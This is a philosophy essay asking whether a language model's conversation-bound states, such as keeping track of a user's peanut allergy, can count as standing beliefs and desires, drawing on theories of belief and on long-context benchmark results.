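# Whether a language model's conversation-bound states can be standing beliefs and desires

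## What a standing belief is, and what a language model keeps during a conversation

A standing belief is a belief that someone has even while thinking about something else. A woman who believes her train leaves at noon still believes it while she packs her bag, and would still believe it if she dozed off. Desires can be standing too. She can want to see her sister at Christmas even while she spends an afternoon filling out tax forms. Philosophers of mind call both of these standing states, and contrast them with occurrent states, which are active at the moment, such as a thought going through someone's head.

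Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, complicate this contrast. A model can take up a fact or a goal from a conversation and use it for hours, yet nothing of it remains in the model when the conversation ends. Suppose a user mentions in her first message that she is allergic to peanuts. The conversation moves on to train times, a cover letter and a quarrel with her landlord. Forty messages later she asks for a noodle recipe, and the model leaves out the peanuts that such recipes usually contain. If a friend had done this, we would readily say the friend had believed all along that the user was allergic. Did the model believe it at message twenty, when the subject was the landlord?

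Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs of any kind. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a range of positions. At one end, sceptics regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error that comes from treating machines as people. At the other, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models plainly answer questions, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can do so. The peanut puzzle is a narrower question about conversation-bound states, which are belief-like or desire-like states that depend on the text of one conversation. It asks what such a state amounts to while it is not in use, and it arises for anyone who grants that a model might have such states.

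### Standing and occurrent

The contrast is usually explained in terms of dispositions. Salt in a dry cupboard is still soluble, because it would dissolve if it were put in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) applies the idea to Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has this belief occurrently on the rare occasions when it crosses his mind, and only dispositionally the rest of the time. Many philosophers picture memory as a warehouse where Harry stores a representation of the claim about ties. The belief becomes occurrent when he retrieves that representation to use in reasoning or planning.

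The same holds for desire on what Timothy Schroeder, a critic of the view, calls the standard theory. According to his summary, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025), desires depend on structures that motivate, not on consciousness, so a desire remains a desire even when the subject isn't thinking about it.

Some philosophers think that beliefs are never occurrent. In *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, Tim Crane argues that to believe something is to take it to be the case, and that beliefs can guide an organism only because they last beyond the moment it acquires them. Without lasting beliefs, an organism would have to learn every fact about its surroundings anew. Crane concludes that persistence is essential to belief. An occurrence, such as a passing thought about ties, ends as soon as the thinker's attention shifts, so it cannot do what beliefs do and is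 not a belief. On his view, what people call an occurrent belief is really a judgement. He has three kinds of episode in mind: making up one's mind, having an existing belief come to mind unbidden, and working out with some effort what one already thinks.

Crane expects the objection that this dispute is only about a word. He replies that a conscious episode ends when we fall asleep and a standing belief does not, so calling both "beliefs" would hide a deep difference. He adds that nobody talks of "occurrent knowledge", though knowledge guides action much as belief does. The point about knowledge seems weak, since a missing phrase proves little, but the point about sleep is harder to dismiss. David Pitt holds the opposite view, that beliefs are essentially conscious. Coleman, in *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief*, rejects both views and argues for beliefs that are both occurrent and unconscious.

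A strict dispositionalist reaches Crane's conclusion for a different reason. If believing consists in having a certain pattern of dispositions, then a passing thought cannot be a belief, and at most it shows that the pattern is there. A language model's reply that takes account of the allergy is also an event. If Crane is right, no such reply can be a belief, and the case for saying that the model believed anything depends on what was there between replies. On the looser usage, one could say that the model had the belief about the allergy at message forty-one without deciding whether it had it at message twenty.

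*The Limits of the Doxastic* (Crane and Farkas 2022) contrasts David Hume's view that a belief is primarily an idea accompanied by a certain feeling with the nineteenth-century philosopher Alexander Bain's view that it is primarily a readiness to act. On Bain's view, for example, someone who believes that a sovereign is worth twenty shillings will accept the coin in exchange for twenty shillings. His approach extends easily to standing states, which involve no feeling. Recent work on belief concentrates mostly on these states.

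### Believing and being ready to believe

In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs, another name for standing beliefs, from mere dispositions to believe. Someone who read last week that garden snails are hermaphrodites, and would say so if the subject came up, has a dispositional belief. Someone sitting with her back to the window as rain begins to fall has only a disposition to believe that it is raining, because she would believe it as soon as she turned round but does not believe it yet. The two people may behave alike once the question has come up, but only the first had the belief beforehand.

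Some cases fall in between and are hard to classify. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than eleven, although few people have ever had that thought. Some philosophers count this as an implicit belief because it follows quickly from something the person has stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that quickness is a matter of degree, so this test draws no sharp line between what people believe implicitly and what they could merely work out.

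In the peanut case, the model may already have had something that amounts to the belief at message twenty. Or it may only have been in a position to form the belief when the recipe came up, because the user's first message was available to it, just as someone who hasn't yet noticed the rain can learn of it by looking out the window.

### Belief by its place in common-sense psychology

Analytic functionalism offers a standard for such cases that does not depend on what the believer is made of. David Lewis illustrated this idea with a bicycle's combination lock in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966). Typical causes and effects define the lock's unlocked state. Setting the right combination typically produces that state, which typically lets the lock open. We can find out which arrangement of metal parts does this by taking the lock apart.

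In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) treats everyday talk about the mind as a folk theory. The theory assigns each kind of mental state a causal role, meaning its connections to sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. A belief is whatever state occupies the role of belief. If physiology shows that a certain neural state occupies that role, the neural state is identical to the belief.

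Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, defines the roles of belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone who desires something is ready to do whatever would help bring it about if her beliefs were correct. Someone who believes something is ready to do whatever would help satisfy her desires if that belief and her others were correct.

Four commonsense claims about these states bear on conversation-bound states:

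- They persist when unused. People do not lose a belief or a desire by falling asleep or changing the subject.
- They combine with other states. The belief that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off rain and wants to stay dry.
- They guide action. If someone wants a result, believes that a certain act would produce it and has no stronger contrary desire, she will typically come to intend the act.
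- Beliefs yield to evidence. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically produces the belief that it is red, and a person who finds out that a belief is false has made a mistake that she ought to put right. Desires differ here, since finding out that something is not so is no reason to stop wanting it.

The word "typically" leaves room for imperfect fit. Just as a lock that sticks in cold weather can still be unlocked, a state can lack some of the causes and effects in a role but have most of them, and fit the role better than any rival. Whether the name still applies is a matter of degree, and depends on which parts of the role matter most. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) emphasizes "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that she lacks it.

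A man with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced his wife, yet he may go on living with the supposed impostor and make little effort to find his wife. Some philosophers deny that he believes what he says, others hold that he does, and a third group says he is somewhere between believing it and not believing it.

For language models, this tolerance matters most with respect to persistence. Crane holds that a state that does not persist is not a belief, whatever its other features. If beliefs are defined by their typical causes and effects, persistence seems more like one criterion among several, and a state that falls short on it might still count as a belief because it meets the others.

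Other accounts define belief differently. Dispositionalists hold that to believe that P is to be disposed to act, and on some versions to think and feel, as though P were true. Interpretationists hold that it is to behave in a pattern that an observer can capture well by attributing that belief. Representationalists hold that it is to have an inner representation of P that plays the right part in reasoning and action. An alien who behaved exactly like a human tax lawyer but had no inner representations would have beliefs according to dispositionalists and interpretationists, but not according to representationalists. Functionalism is compatible with versions of all three accounts.

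If conversation-bound states are not beliefs, they may be something similar, such as judgements, suppositions or acceptances. A judgement is the event of taking something to be true. To suppose a claim is to treat it as true to see what follows, without committing to its truth. Acceptance is a policy of using a claim as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it, as when a scientist builds on a theory that she doubts is literally true.

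### What changes in the model and what does not

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers attached to the connections between its units, over a vast number of examples until the network predicts text well. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, yields a probability for each possible next token. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model given "To be or not to" might rate "be" as most probable. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred forward passes.

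During each pass, a mechanism called attention lets tokens affect one another. Each token starts as a generic list of numbers. Layer by layer, attention mixes in information from other tokens (in chatbots, only earlier ones), in proportions that depend on their relevance. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The network computes these proportions anew for each text, so they are not among the weights set in training.

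Attention also lets the network draw on the user's first message when it computes the tokens of the noodle recipe forty messages later, if that message is still within the context window. The context window is the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once. The transcript is the stored text of the conversation, including any instructions from the company that runs the chatbot.

| Part | What happens to it during a conversation |
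|---|---|
| Weights | Stay the same, as they do across all conversations with that model |
| Transcript | Grows with every message |
| Context window | Keeps its maximum size, while the text inside it changes |
| Results of forward passes | New for each token, though servers often keep some intermediate results to save work |

No forward pass needs to run for the conversation between messages. At message twenty, the user's remark about a peanut allergy has left no trace in the weights, so it doesn't affect what the same model tells another user at that moment. The transcript can't be the belief by itself either, since a printout of the conversation has no beliefs. The best candidate for a standing state is the transcript and the network together. The transcript contains the user's remark, and the network's weights are such that, given this text and a request for a recipe, it would leave out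 the peanuts.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would probably want more than this. They write that language models by themselves "can't form memories", and they attribute beliefs instead to language agents, which are systems that add files and planning software to a model. Their main example is a set of simulated townspeople whose observations go into a running record in plain English. They argue that the best candidate for such an agent's belief that P is a sentence in the record stating that P. But it is hard to see why a sentence in an agent's record could be a belief while a sentence in a transcript could not. In both cases, text stored outside the weights enters the network and affects its output. The agent's software selects relevant memories, whereas a plain chatbot normally gets the whole transcript, but this seems to be only a difference in how the text is stored and retrieved.

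A sceptic can use the similarity to argue the opposite. Crane's organism without lasting beliefs has to learn each fact anew, and a language model may likewise have to take in the remark about peanuts again each time it produces a token. That description is fair if the transcript is part of the model's surroundings, where the model can readily find the fact again. But if the transcript is part of the model's own state, as a memory is part of a person's, then the model has kept the fact since the first message.

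## A fact told early in a conversation and used much later

Whether the model has kept the remark about peanuts, or can only look it up, depends on how the remark affects its behaviour over the whole conversation. Suppose that when the user asks for her noodle recipe, forty messages after mentioning the allergy, the model suggests toasted sesame seeds instead of the usual crushed peanuts. She asks for a second dish, and the model rules out chicken satay because the sauce contains peanuts. When it orders the ingredients from a supermarket's website, it picks a chilli oil without peanuts. The next day she returns to the conversation and writes that an allergist has retested her and she can eat peanuts. When she next asks for noodles, the model includes peanuts in the recipe.

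A friend with a standing belief about her allergy would do all of this.

### What the state has to do

The model should not use the state between the first message and the recipe. A peanut allergy has no bearing on a cover letter, and a model that mentioned peanuts in one would be malfunctioning. But a model with no such state wouldn't mention them either. To tell whether the state exists during this period, we need to know what the model would have done if she had asked for a recipe at message twenty.

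This is hard to find out with a person, because the question brings the allergy to mind, but it is easy with a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers can reset a model's memory at will. An experimenter can therefore copy the transcript up to message twenty, add a request for noodles to the copy and read the answer without affecting the original conversation. If the model responds with a recipe without peanuts, the disposition was there at message twenty.

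That doesn't settle whether the model had the belief or only a disposition to form it. Audi's woman with her back to the window may well leave without her umbrella, whereas someone who believes it is raining takes it without a reminder. So the better sign of a belief is that the model uses the fact when nothing in the request points to it. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, makes a similar distinction for a robot that assists a nurse. He thinks we will find it useful to describe a robot that rolls straight to the drawer with the pills differently from one that has to search for them.

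Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, measured the gap between reporting a fact and using it unprompted. They wrote 125 tasks, each pairing a fact about a user with a later request that the fact ought to affect. In one task, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither the request nor the remark about the allergy says so, so the model has to make the connection itself. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, handled 105 of the 125 requests (84%) properly when the fact was in its context window next to the request.

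The researchers then attached the same model to six memory systems, which store a user's remarks outside the context window and fetch whichever ones resemble the latest request. The best of these systems answered every direct question about the stored facts, but none scored above 14.4% on the indirect requests. A system that can name the allergy and then recommend almond flour is much like the woman at the window, since it finds the fact only when something prompts it to look. With the remark in its context window, the model scored 84.0%, so it usually doesn't need such a prompt. This is limited evidence about the peanut conversation, because Li and colleagues put the fact beside the request, whereas the allergy was mentioned forty messages earlier. GPT-5-mini also graded the answers, including its own.

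The satay case also requires the model to combine the allergy with what it knows about food. If it recommends satay, the fault may be in its knowledge of satay rather than its memory of the allergy. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* describes a similar case in which Joe's fridge is full of Budweiser, but he doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer. It would be too simple to say that Joe doesn't know what is in his fridge. Li and colleagues can separate the two faults because their direct questions show whether a system has stored the fact, and the test with the fact in view shows whether the model can make the connection.

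The allergy also has to guide the model's actions. For a chatbot, acting mostly means writing a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that makes other software run a search or place an order. A model could avoid peanuts in everything it writes to the user and still order peanut oil. It could also avoid an ingredient without being helpful. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of how models learn from their context, includes a recipe assistant whose instructions rule out peanuts and dairy. When a user asked for oxtail "mac and cheese", GPT-5.2 rightly avoided dairy but didn't combine that rule well with what the user wanted, and failed to produce a proper dairy-free recipe. This is a single example, and the rule was in the company's instructions, where a model has more reason to look for rules than in a passing remark.

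Finally, the state should change when the user corrects what she said earlier. When she reports her new test result, her first message is still in the transcript, so the model must treat the later message as overriding the earlier one. The state should also stay the same when she adds text that isn't evidence for or against her allergy, such as a long article about the health benefits of peanut butter.

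### How well current models use distant text

Forty ordinary messages might come to ten or twenty thousand tokens, and developers now test their models on much longer texts. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes a common test called Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution (MRCR). The model receives a long conversation in which a user has asked for many essays, poems and similar pieces, and it must reproduce the one that answered a particular request.

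OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its newest public model, gives results for a version of the test with eight such "needles" in the conversation. Astra scored 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it reports the best score at any effort setting for each test. Still, if they are even roughly right, distance alone is no longer much of an obstacle to finding a passage in a conversation as long as the user's.

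Models had more trouble with harder searches. Jain and Velingker filled about 128,000 tokens with random strings of letters and asked models to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. They tested frontier models from earlier in 2026, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did well on the simplest versions, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added decoys, such as runs with one pair out of order. In a related task, where the words had to contain certain strings, most models did much worse when asked for all matching sequences instead of any one, even though the text contained only one, so the right answer was the same. Claude Opus 4.6 improved.

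Remembering an allergy is a far easier search than these, since the fact is stated in one plain sentence. But it is harder than MRCR in one way, because the user asks for noodles without telling the model to look for anything. MRCR tests whether a model can find distant text when explicitly asked, and Li and colleagues tested whether it uses a nearby fact unprompted. In the peanut conversation, the model has to use a distant fact unprompted, so neither score carries over directly.

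A model can also find a fact without using it. One that could recite the first message word for word might still include peanuts in the noodle recipe. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, could still retrieve the relevant information fairly well from up to about 30,000 tokens of text, while their success at solving problems with it dropped drastically. Both models are old now, but the distinction between finding a fact and using it applies to any model.

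Results for models that act through tools are more mixed than the MRCR scores. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models got more than 70% of tasks right when the description of their surroundings took up 8,000 tokens, but accuracy fell quickly as the description grew. From around 32,000 tokens, the leading models pulled ahead of the open-source ones, and in the longer settings they were two to three times as accurate. *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which models build web pages over many rounds of feedback, found that even models that coped with long contexts, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were prone to forgetting. OpenAI writes that its earlier models sometimes mistook a new instruction for a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. It claims that Astra does this less, but gives no figure.

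If a conversation outgrows the context window, the user's remark may drop out. In LOCA-bench, this forced models to call their tools again to recover lost information, which looks much more like relearning a fact than remembering it. Other systems replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, and OpenAI admits that summaries can leave out details. A model whose summary omits the allergy is like someone who has forgotten it. While the remark stays in the context window, and the conversation is no longer than this one, a current model would very probably leave out the peanuts.

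### Schwitzgebel's dispositional profile

On Schwitzgebel's account, to believe something is to fit a certain profile of dispositions well enough. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Being hot-tempered means tending to snap at people, stay angry after a quarrel and so on, whatever in the brain is responsible. No single disposition is necessary. The profile for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, and cognitive ones, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. It also includes phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise on finding the fridge empty.

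Applied to the user's allergy, the profile comes out like this:

| Disposition | Kind | Does the model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| To say that she is allergic, if she asks | Behavioural | Yes |
| To leave peanuts out of her recipes and orders | Behavioural | Usually |
| To conclude that satay is unsafe for her | Cognitive | Usually, if it knows what is in satay |
| To drop the idea when she reports a new test result | Cognitive | Probably, though it may also drop it for worse reasons |
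| To feel alarm on noticing peanuts in her dinner | Phenomenal | Unknown, and no if models have no experiences |

The friend who believes she is allergic feels nothing about peanuts while they discuss her landlord, but the profile requires that he would feel something if he saw her reach for the satay. A model may never feel anything, even at message forty-one. Schwitzgebel concludes that a being without conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer, one that fits an important part of the profile and departs sharply from another.

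He doesn't think that this will settle how we talk. For practical purposes he introduces "belief*", which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. A language model believes* that P if it affirms P when asked, often relies on P where P is relevant, rarely denies P or claims not to know, and draws the obvious conclusions from P. This pattern must also be fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up. In March 2025 he judged that language models generally failed these conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, and then listed the elements in an order that made the answer cobalt. But he was ready to grant models a belief* that Paris is the capital of France, since they answered consistently about that. The user's allergy seems closer to the Paris case, because it is stated plainly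 in the transcript and the model doesn't have to work it out. The model therefore believes* that she is allergic, unless the stability condition requires a belief* to last longer than a conversation.

Some lapses are excusable and don't count against a belief. Joe still believes there is beer in the fridge if he keeps quiet about it because speaking would set off a bomb, or if he blacks out for a moment. The pauses between messages, when the network computes nothing for this conversation, seem as excusable as a blackout. Schwitzgebel treats distraction as a weaker excuse, which can leave it vague what a person believes. That excuse might cover a model that forgets the allergy only in the middle of a very long and cluttered task, but not one that forgets it in every third recipe.

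Herrmann and Levinstein think a model's behaviour offers too little evidence, so they would look inside the network for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. Their four requirements for such a representation are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all matters of degree. Looking inside the network guards against a possible mistake about the peanut case. Suppose the user had pasted in a short story about a boy who is allergic to shellfish. A model that then kept prawns out of her dinner would be reacting to allergy words in the text, without registering whose allergy it was or whether it was real.

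Some evidence suggests that networks can build an internal record of a situation described only in the current text. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses a small language model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program, given only the model's internal activity, identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The position in a game depends on the moves made so far, much as the fact about the allergy depends on the first message. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models represent the world in this temporary activity. They are less sure that models have beliefs, because they think belief also requires robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive.

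### How easily a conversation changes a model's views

Beliefs should change in response to evidence, but not in response to everything. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the same questions again. They recorded the models' stated beliefs, such as being against eating animals, and also their behaviour, such as booking a vegan restaurant. To measure behaviour, they had the models choose actions or tools that implied one side or the other.

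In one part of the study, two models from different companies debated 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. When the other model followed a set strategy of supplying facts and data, the shift in stated beliefs rose to 72.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated beliefs shifted much less, by 24.9%, but its behaviour shifted by 40.0%. In another part, models read political books and documents of up to 80,000 words without anyone trying to persuade them. Grok 4's answers to political survey questions shifted by 27.2% and GPT-5's by 13.5%.

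The debate results are weaker evidence against belief than they look. The researchers generated dilemmas with no obviously correct option and chose cases on which the two models disagreed. Anyone who hears ten rounds of argument against their position on such a question has some reason to reconsider. A person who changed her mind would have had a belief beforehand, though not a firm one. The same seems true of GPT-5, so far as it has beliefs at all.

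The reading results are more troubling, because the models seem to have shifted partly for no good reason. Geng and colleagues blacked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. Even without the 200 most relevant sentences, Grok 4 shifted in 90.0% of cases after reading conservative texts. The researchers conclude that the general slant of the reading matters more than any particular information in it. Their test is fairly crude, as they acknowledge, because it picks out sentences by similarity of meaning, and the rest of a long political book may still contain plenty of argument. But if they are right, the shifts count against these states being beliefs, and not just against their being firm, because a state that changes with the tone of the surrounding text, whatever the evidence, lacks one of the features by which we recognize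 beliefs.

Geng and colleagues took their persuasion strategies from research on people but tested no human participants, so the 54.7% doesn't show that GPT-5 is easier to persuade than a person. A fair comparison would put people through the same ten rounds on the same dilemmas, against the same opponent. Geng and colleagues also measured the shifts immediately after each task, so we don't know whether a new view would survive forty messages about something else.

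They varied the length of the persuasion from two rounds to ten. GPT-5's and Claude 4 Sonnet's statements changed early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing. Schwitzgebel's in-between cases involve this kind of split. If the user pastes in her article about peanut butter, and the model still says that she is allergic but puts peanut oil in her shopping basket, neither "it believes she is allergic" nor "it doesn't" would describe the model well.

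## A belief held for one minute

A conversation with a chatbot may last only ten minutes, and whatever the model believes about the user's allergy may end with it. People have short-lived beliefs too, and it is easier to see in their case whether a belief can be too brief to be a standing belief.

A traveller reads on a departures board that her flight leaves from gate 14. She sits down with her back to the board and becomes absorbed in a novel. A minute later she dies suddenly, without having thought of the gate again. Did she have a standing belief that her flight left from gate 14?

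It seems that she did hold the belief. If her husband had rung halfway through that minute and asked for the gate, she would have told him without turning round. Nobody rang, but the claim still has content. Ludwig Wittgenstein makes a similar point about meaning in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). When I report what I meant by a remark, I am partly reporting what I would have answered if someone had asked me then. He writes that this is a statement about the past, even though it is only a conditional.

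### Three kinds of lasting

Someone who denies that the traveller had the belief probably thinks that beliefs have to last. That could mean any of these:

- A minimum time on the clock. The state has to exist for at least so many minutes or hours.
- The capacity to last. The state would continue if nothing interfered, whether or not it actually does.
- Persistence through non-use. The state continues while the subject is busy with other things.

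Two more cases help to separate them. A man leaves his car on level 3 of a car park, spends the afternoon in a museum and walks straight back to level 3. By the next morning he has forgotten the level. A woman falling asleep thinks that next door's dog hasn't barked all day, but the thought vanishes so quickly that she couldn't say what it was if someone asked her a second later.

| Case | Minimum time | Capacity to last | Persistence through non-use |
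|---|---|---|---|
| The gate | Fails if the minimum is over a minute | Yes | Yes, for a minute |
| The parking space | Fails if the minimum is over an afternoon | Yes, for some hours | Yes, for an afternoon |
| The vanishing thought | Fails any ordinary minimum | No | No |

Suppose a belief had to last at least five minutes. Another passenger reads the same board at the same moment, sits down beside the traveller and lives to catch the plane. For the first minute, the two women are alike in every way relevant to the gate. A defender of the minimum could say that the passenger had the belief from the start and the traveller never did. Then whether someone believes something now can depend on whether an artery bursts later. This isn't absurd in itself, since whether today is the first day of a long war also depends on what happens later. But we use beliefs to explain what people do at the time.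 If both women had directed their husbands to gate 14 after thirty seconds, we would want to explain both actions the same way.

The defender could say instead that neither woman believed it until five minutes had passed. That treats them alike, but it implies that the surviving passenger directs her husband to a gate she doesn't yet believe is hers. It is also hard to see what she gains at five minutes that she lacked at four.

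Schwitzgebel's comparison of beliefs with personality traits gives more support to the idea that a belief must last a minimum time, but beliefs and traits seem to differ on exactly this point. Nobody is hot-tempered for just one minute. A man who snaps at a waiter, but is mild before and afterwards, has had a bad moment. If believing is like having a trait, perhaps nobody can believe something for just one minute either. But traits usually form and change slowly, and one outburst is poor evidence that the man was ready to snap at anyone else. People pick up a belief about a gate at a glance, and can use it at once in many ways.

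Duration isn't sufficient either. Suppose a passenger who is bad with numbers mutters "fourteen, fourteen" for ten minutes as he crosses the terminal, and would forget the number as soon as he stopped. He has had gate 14 in mind for far longer than the traveller had, but only she could read a novel and still remember it afterwards. Even her one minute is a real test, because people who can't rehearse a short string of letters often forget it within half a minute.

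The capacity to last looks more promising, though a lot depends on what counts as interference. Death counts, but a change of topic can't, because then the woman's vanishing thought would have the capacity too, since it might have lasted if her mind had stayed where it was. The capacity also can't require lasting for ever. The man in the museum forgot the level overnight, in the ordinary way, and we would still say that he knew all afternoon where his car was. The state has to be one that would outlast the person's attention for a reasonable while under ordinary conditions.

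A state doesn't seem to have to go unused to be a standing belief. Suppose the traveller had died a few seconds after reading the board, with her eyes still on it. If her brain had already stored the number, so that she would have remembered it while reading her novel, she seems to have had the belief, just as salt that never gets wet is still soluble. If she died before her brain could store anything, she only made a judgement. So a belief needs time to form, but how much depends on how the believer works, and it might be much less in a computer than in a brain.

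### Wittgenstein on a second of hope

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether someone could feel ardent love or hope for one second, no matter what came before or after it. He replies that what is happening now has significance "in these surroundings". His reply concerns context, though his question may seem to support a minimum duration.

He then imagines sitting in his room, hoping that someone will come and bring him money. He asks whether one minute of this, cut out of its context, would still be hoping. The words he spoke in that minute would no longer belong to our language, and the institution of money might not exist. He compares this with a minute of a coronation. In a society where gold is the cheapest metal and people think its gleam vulgar, the same crown on the same head would be a parody of a respectable hat.

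The traveller's belief also lasts only a minute, but it still has its surroundings. She has learned to read, knows what gates are for and has bought a ticket. Only what would have come afterwards is missing, and she can have the belief without it, just as a man who dies a minute after being crowned was king for that minute. A parrot that squawks "gate 14" lacks these surroundings, so it would have no belief about a gate even if it kept squawking for a year.

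Wittgenstein's remarks on grief are harder to reconcile with very short states. "For a second he felt violent pain" sounds ordinary, but "For a second he felt deep grief" sounds odd, and he suggests this isn't only because it is rare. He describes grief as a pattern that recurs in our lives with variations. If a man's expressions of sorrow and joy alternated with the ticking of a clock, neither pattern would form.

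Belief, like grief, requires a pattern in what a person says and does. Someone who switched between answering "gate 14" and "gate 15" at every tick of the clock would believe neither, even if she went on like this all day. But a belief needs much less of a pattern than grief does. Wittgenstein says that when he sat down on a chair, of course he believed it would bear him, although the thought of its collapsing never crossed his mind. He showed this belief only by sitting down.

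In notes on the philosophy of psychology from the late 1940s, Wittgenstein separates believing, knowing and intending from states of consciousness such as hearing a tone or feeling a pain. He provisionally calls the first group dispositions, and says that they are not interrupted by a break in consciousness or a shift of attention. A patient under anaesthetic stops having a toothache but still believes that her daughter's birthday is on Friday. *Philosophical Investigations* gives a similar everyday example. We say that we are expecting a visitor even when we aren't thinking about him, meaning that we would be surprised if he didn't come.

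These remarks support the view that a belief persists while it isn't being used, and they explain why the traveller's belief doesn't stop when she opens her novel. They don't show that whatever survives a break in consciousness is a belief, since a scar and the ability to whistle survive it too. They also don't explain what keeps the belief in place. Wittgenstein would probably have thought that we shouldn't start with that question. He says that an opinion is a state of a person, such as Mr N.N., and directs us to the signs by which we judge that someone has formed or changed an opinion. By those signs, the traveller formed her opinion when she read the board and never changed it.

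### Stability without a clock

Some philosophers hold that a state must be stable to be a belief, or that a belief must be stable to be rational, and stability seems to be a matter of time. Discussions usually start with David Hume, whose best-known definition of belief, a lively idea related to a present impression, seems to describe a passing event. Louis Loeb (2004), in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look*, argues that Hume considers steadiness essential to belief. On this reading, beliefs are steady dispositions that produce lively ideas when something triggers them.

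Loeb points to a passage where Hume says that nature has given some ideas of good and evil, but not all, the power to move the will. Idle fictions have no effect, while the ideas of things we believe in affect our passions much as sense impressions do, though less strongly. In *Stability and Partiality in Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Erin Kelly writes that stable beliefs, as Loeb reads Hume, steadily influence thought, feeling and action, and let us form interests and plan for the future. She contrasts them with ideas that are "momentary", "floating" and "loose".

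Although "momentary" refers to time, a momentary idea seems to fall short because it is gone before it can organize anything. The traveller's belief lasts only a minute, but it organizes her behavior by letting her sit down and read without watching the board, and it would have taken her to the right gate.

On Loeb's reading of Hume, beliefs are unsettled mostly by conflict with other beliefs and by the reflection that reveals such conflicts. *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise*, a review of Loeb's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses Hume's example of a man hanging over a precipice in an iron cage. He has good evidence that he is safe, but he can't help feeling afraid when he looks down. The reviewer thinks the fear itself can dislodge his belief that he is safe. His belief may be less steady than the traveller's, however long he hangs there.

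Loeb also asks which periods of a person's life matter when we judge whether her beliefs have a stable source. Hume thinks that intense philosophical reflection undermines nearly every belief, so a philosopher who plays backgammon in the afternoon and doubts everything in the evening is a hard case. We could judge all her beliefs by how they would hold up in her most reflective hours, or by how they hold up on average. On what Loeb calls the temporal version, we would judge her afternoon beliefs by how they hold up in her unreflective afternoons. This version specifies which part of her life to look at, but not how long a belief must last. Loeb's *Integrating Hume's Accounts of Belief and Justification* offers a reading on which a belief is justified, other things being equal, if its influence would remain steady under suitable reflection, and a belief can meet that condition even if the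 person has no time left to reflect.

A belief can even become less steady over time. Hume observes that our conviction fades as a memory becomes more remote. Loeb replies that reflection can restore it, if the believer has good reason to think that her long-term memory is accurate. The man in the museum might be a little less sure at five o'clock than at one that his car is on level 3, and then recover his confidence when he recalls that he has never lost his car.

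Hannes Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, gives stability a precise form, in terms of probability. His theory concerns rational belief, so it leaves room for beliefs that are irrational and unstable. Take X to be the strongest proposition that someone believes, the one that sums up all her beliefs on some matter. The theory requires that

P(X | Y) > 1/2 for every Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero.

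P(X | Y) is the probability of X given Y. In words, X must remain more likely than not whatever she might learn, as long as what she learns doesn't rule X out. (A stricter version can put the threshold higher than one half.)

For simplicity, suppose that people at the airport can learn only that certain gates have been ruled out. The traveller read the board from a distance, and gives gate 14 a probability of 0.9 and gate 19 a probability of 0.1. "Gate 14" is stable because news compatible with it either rules out nothing, which leaves its probability at 0.9, or rules out gate 19, which raises it to 1.

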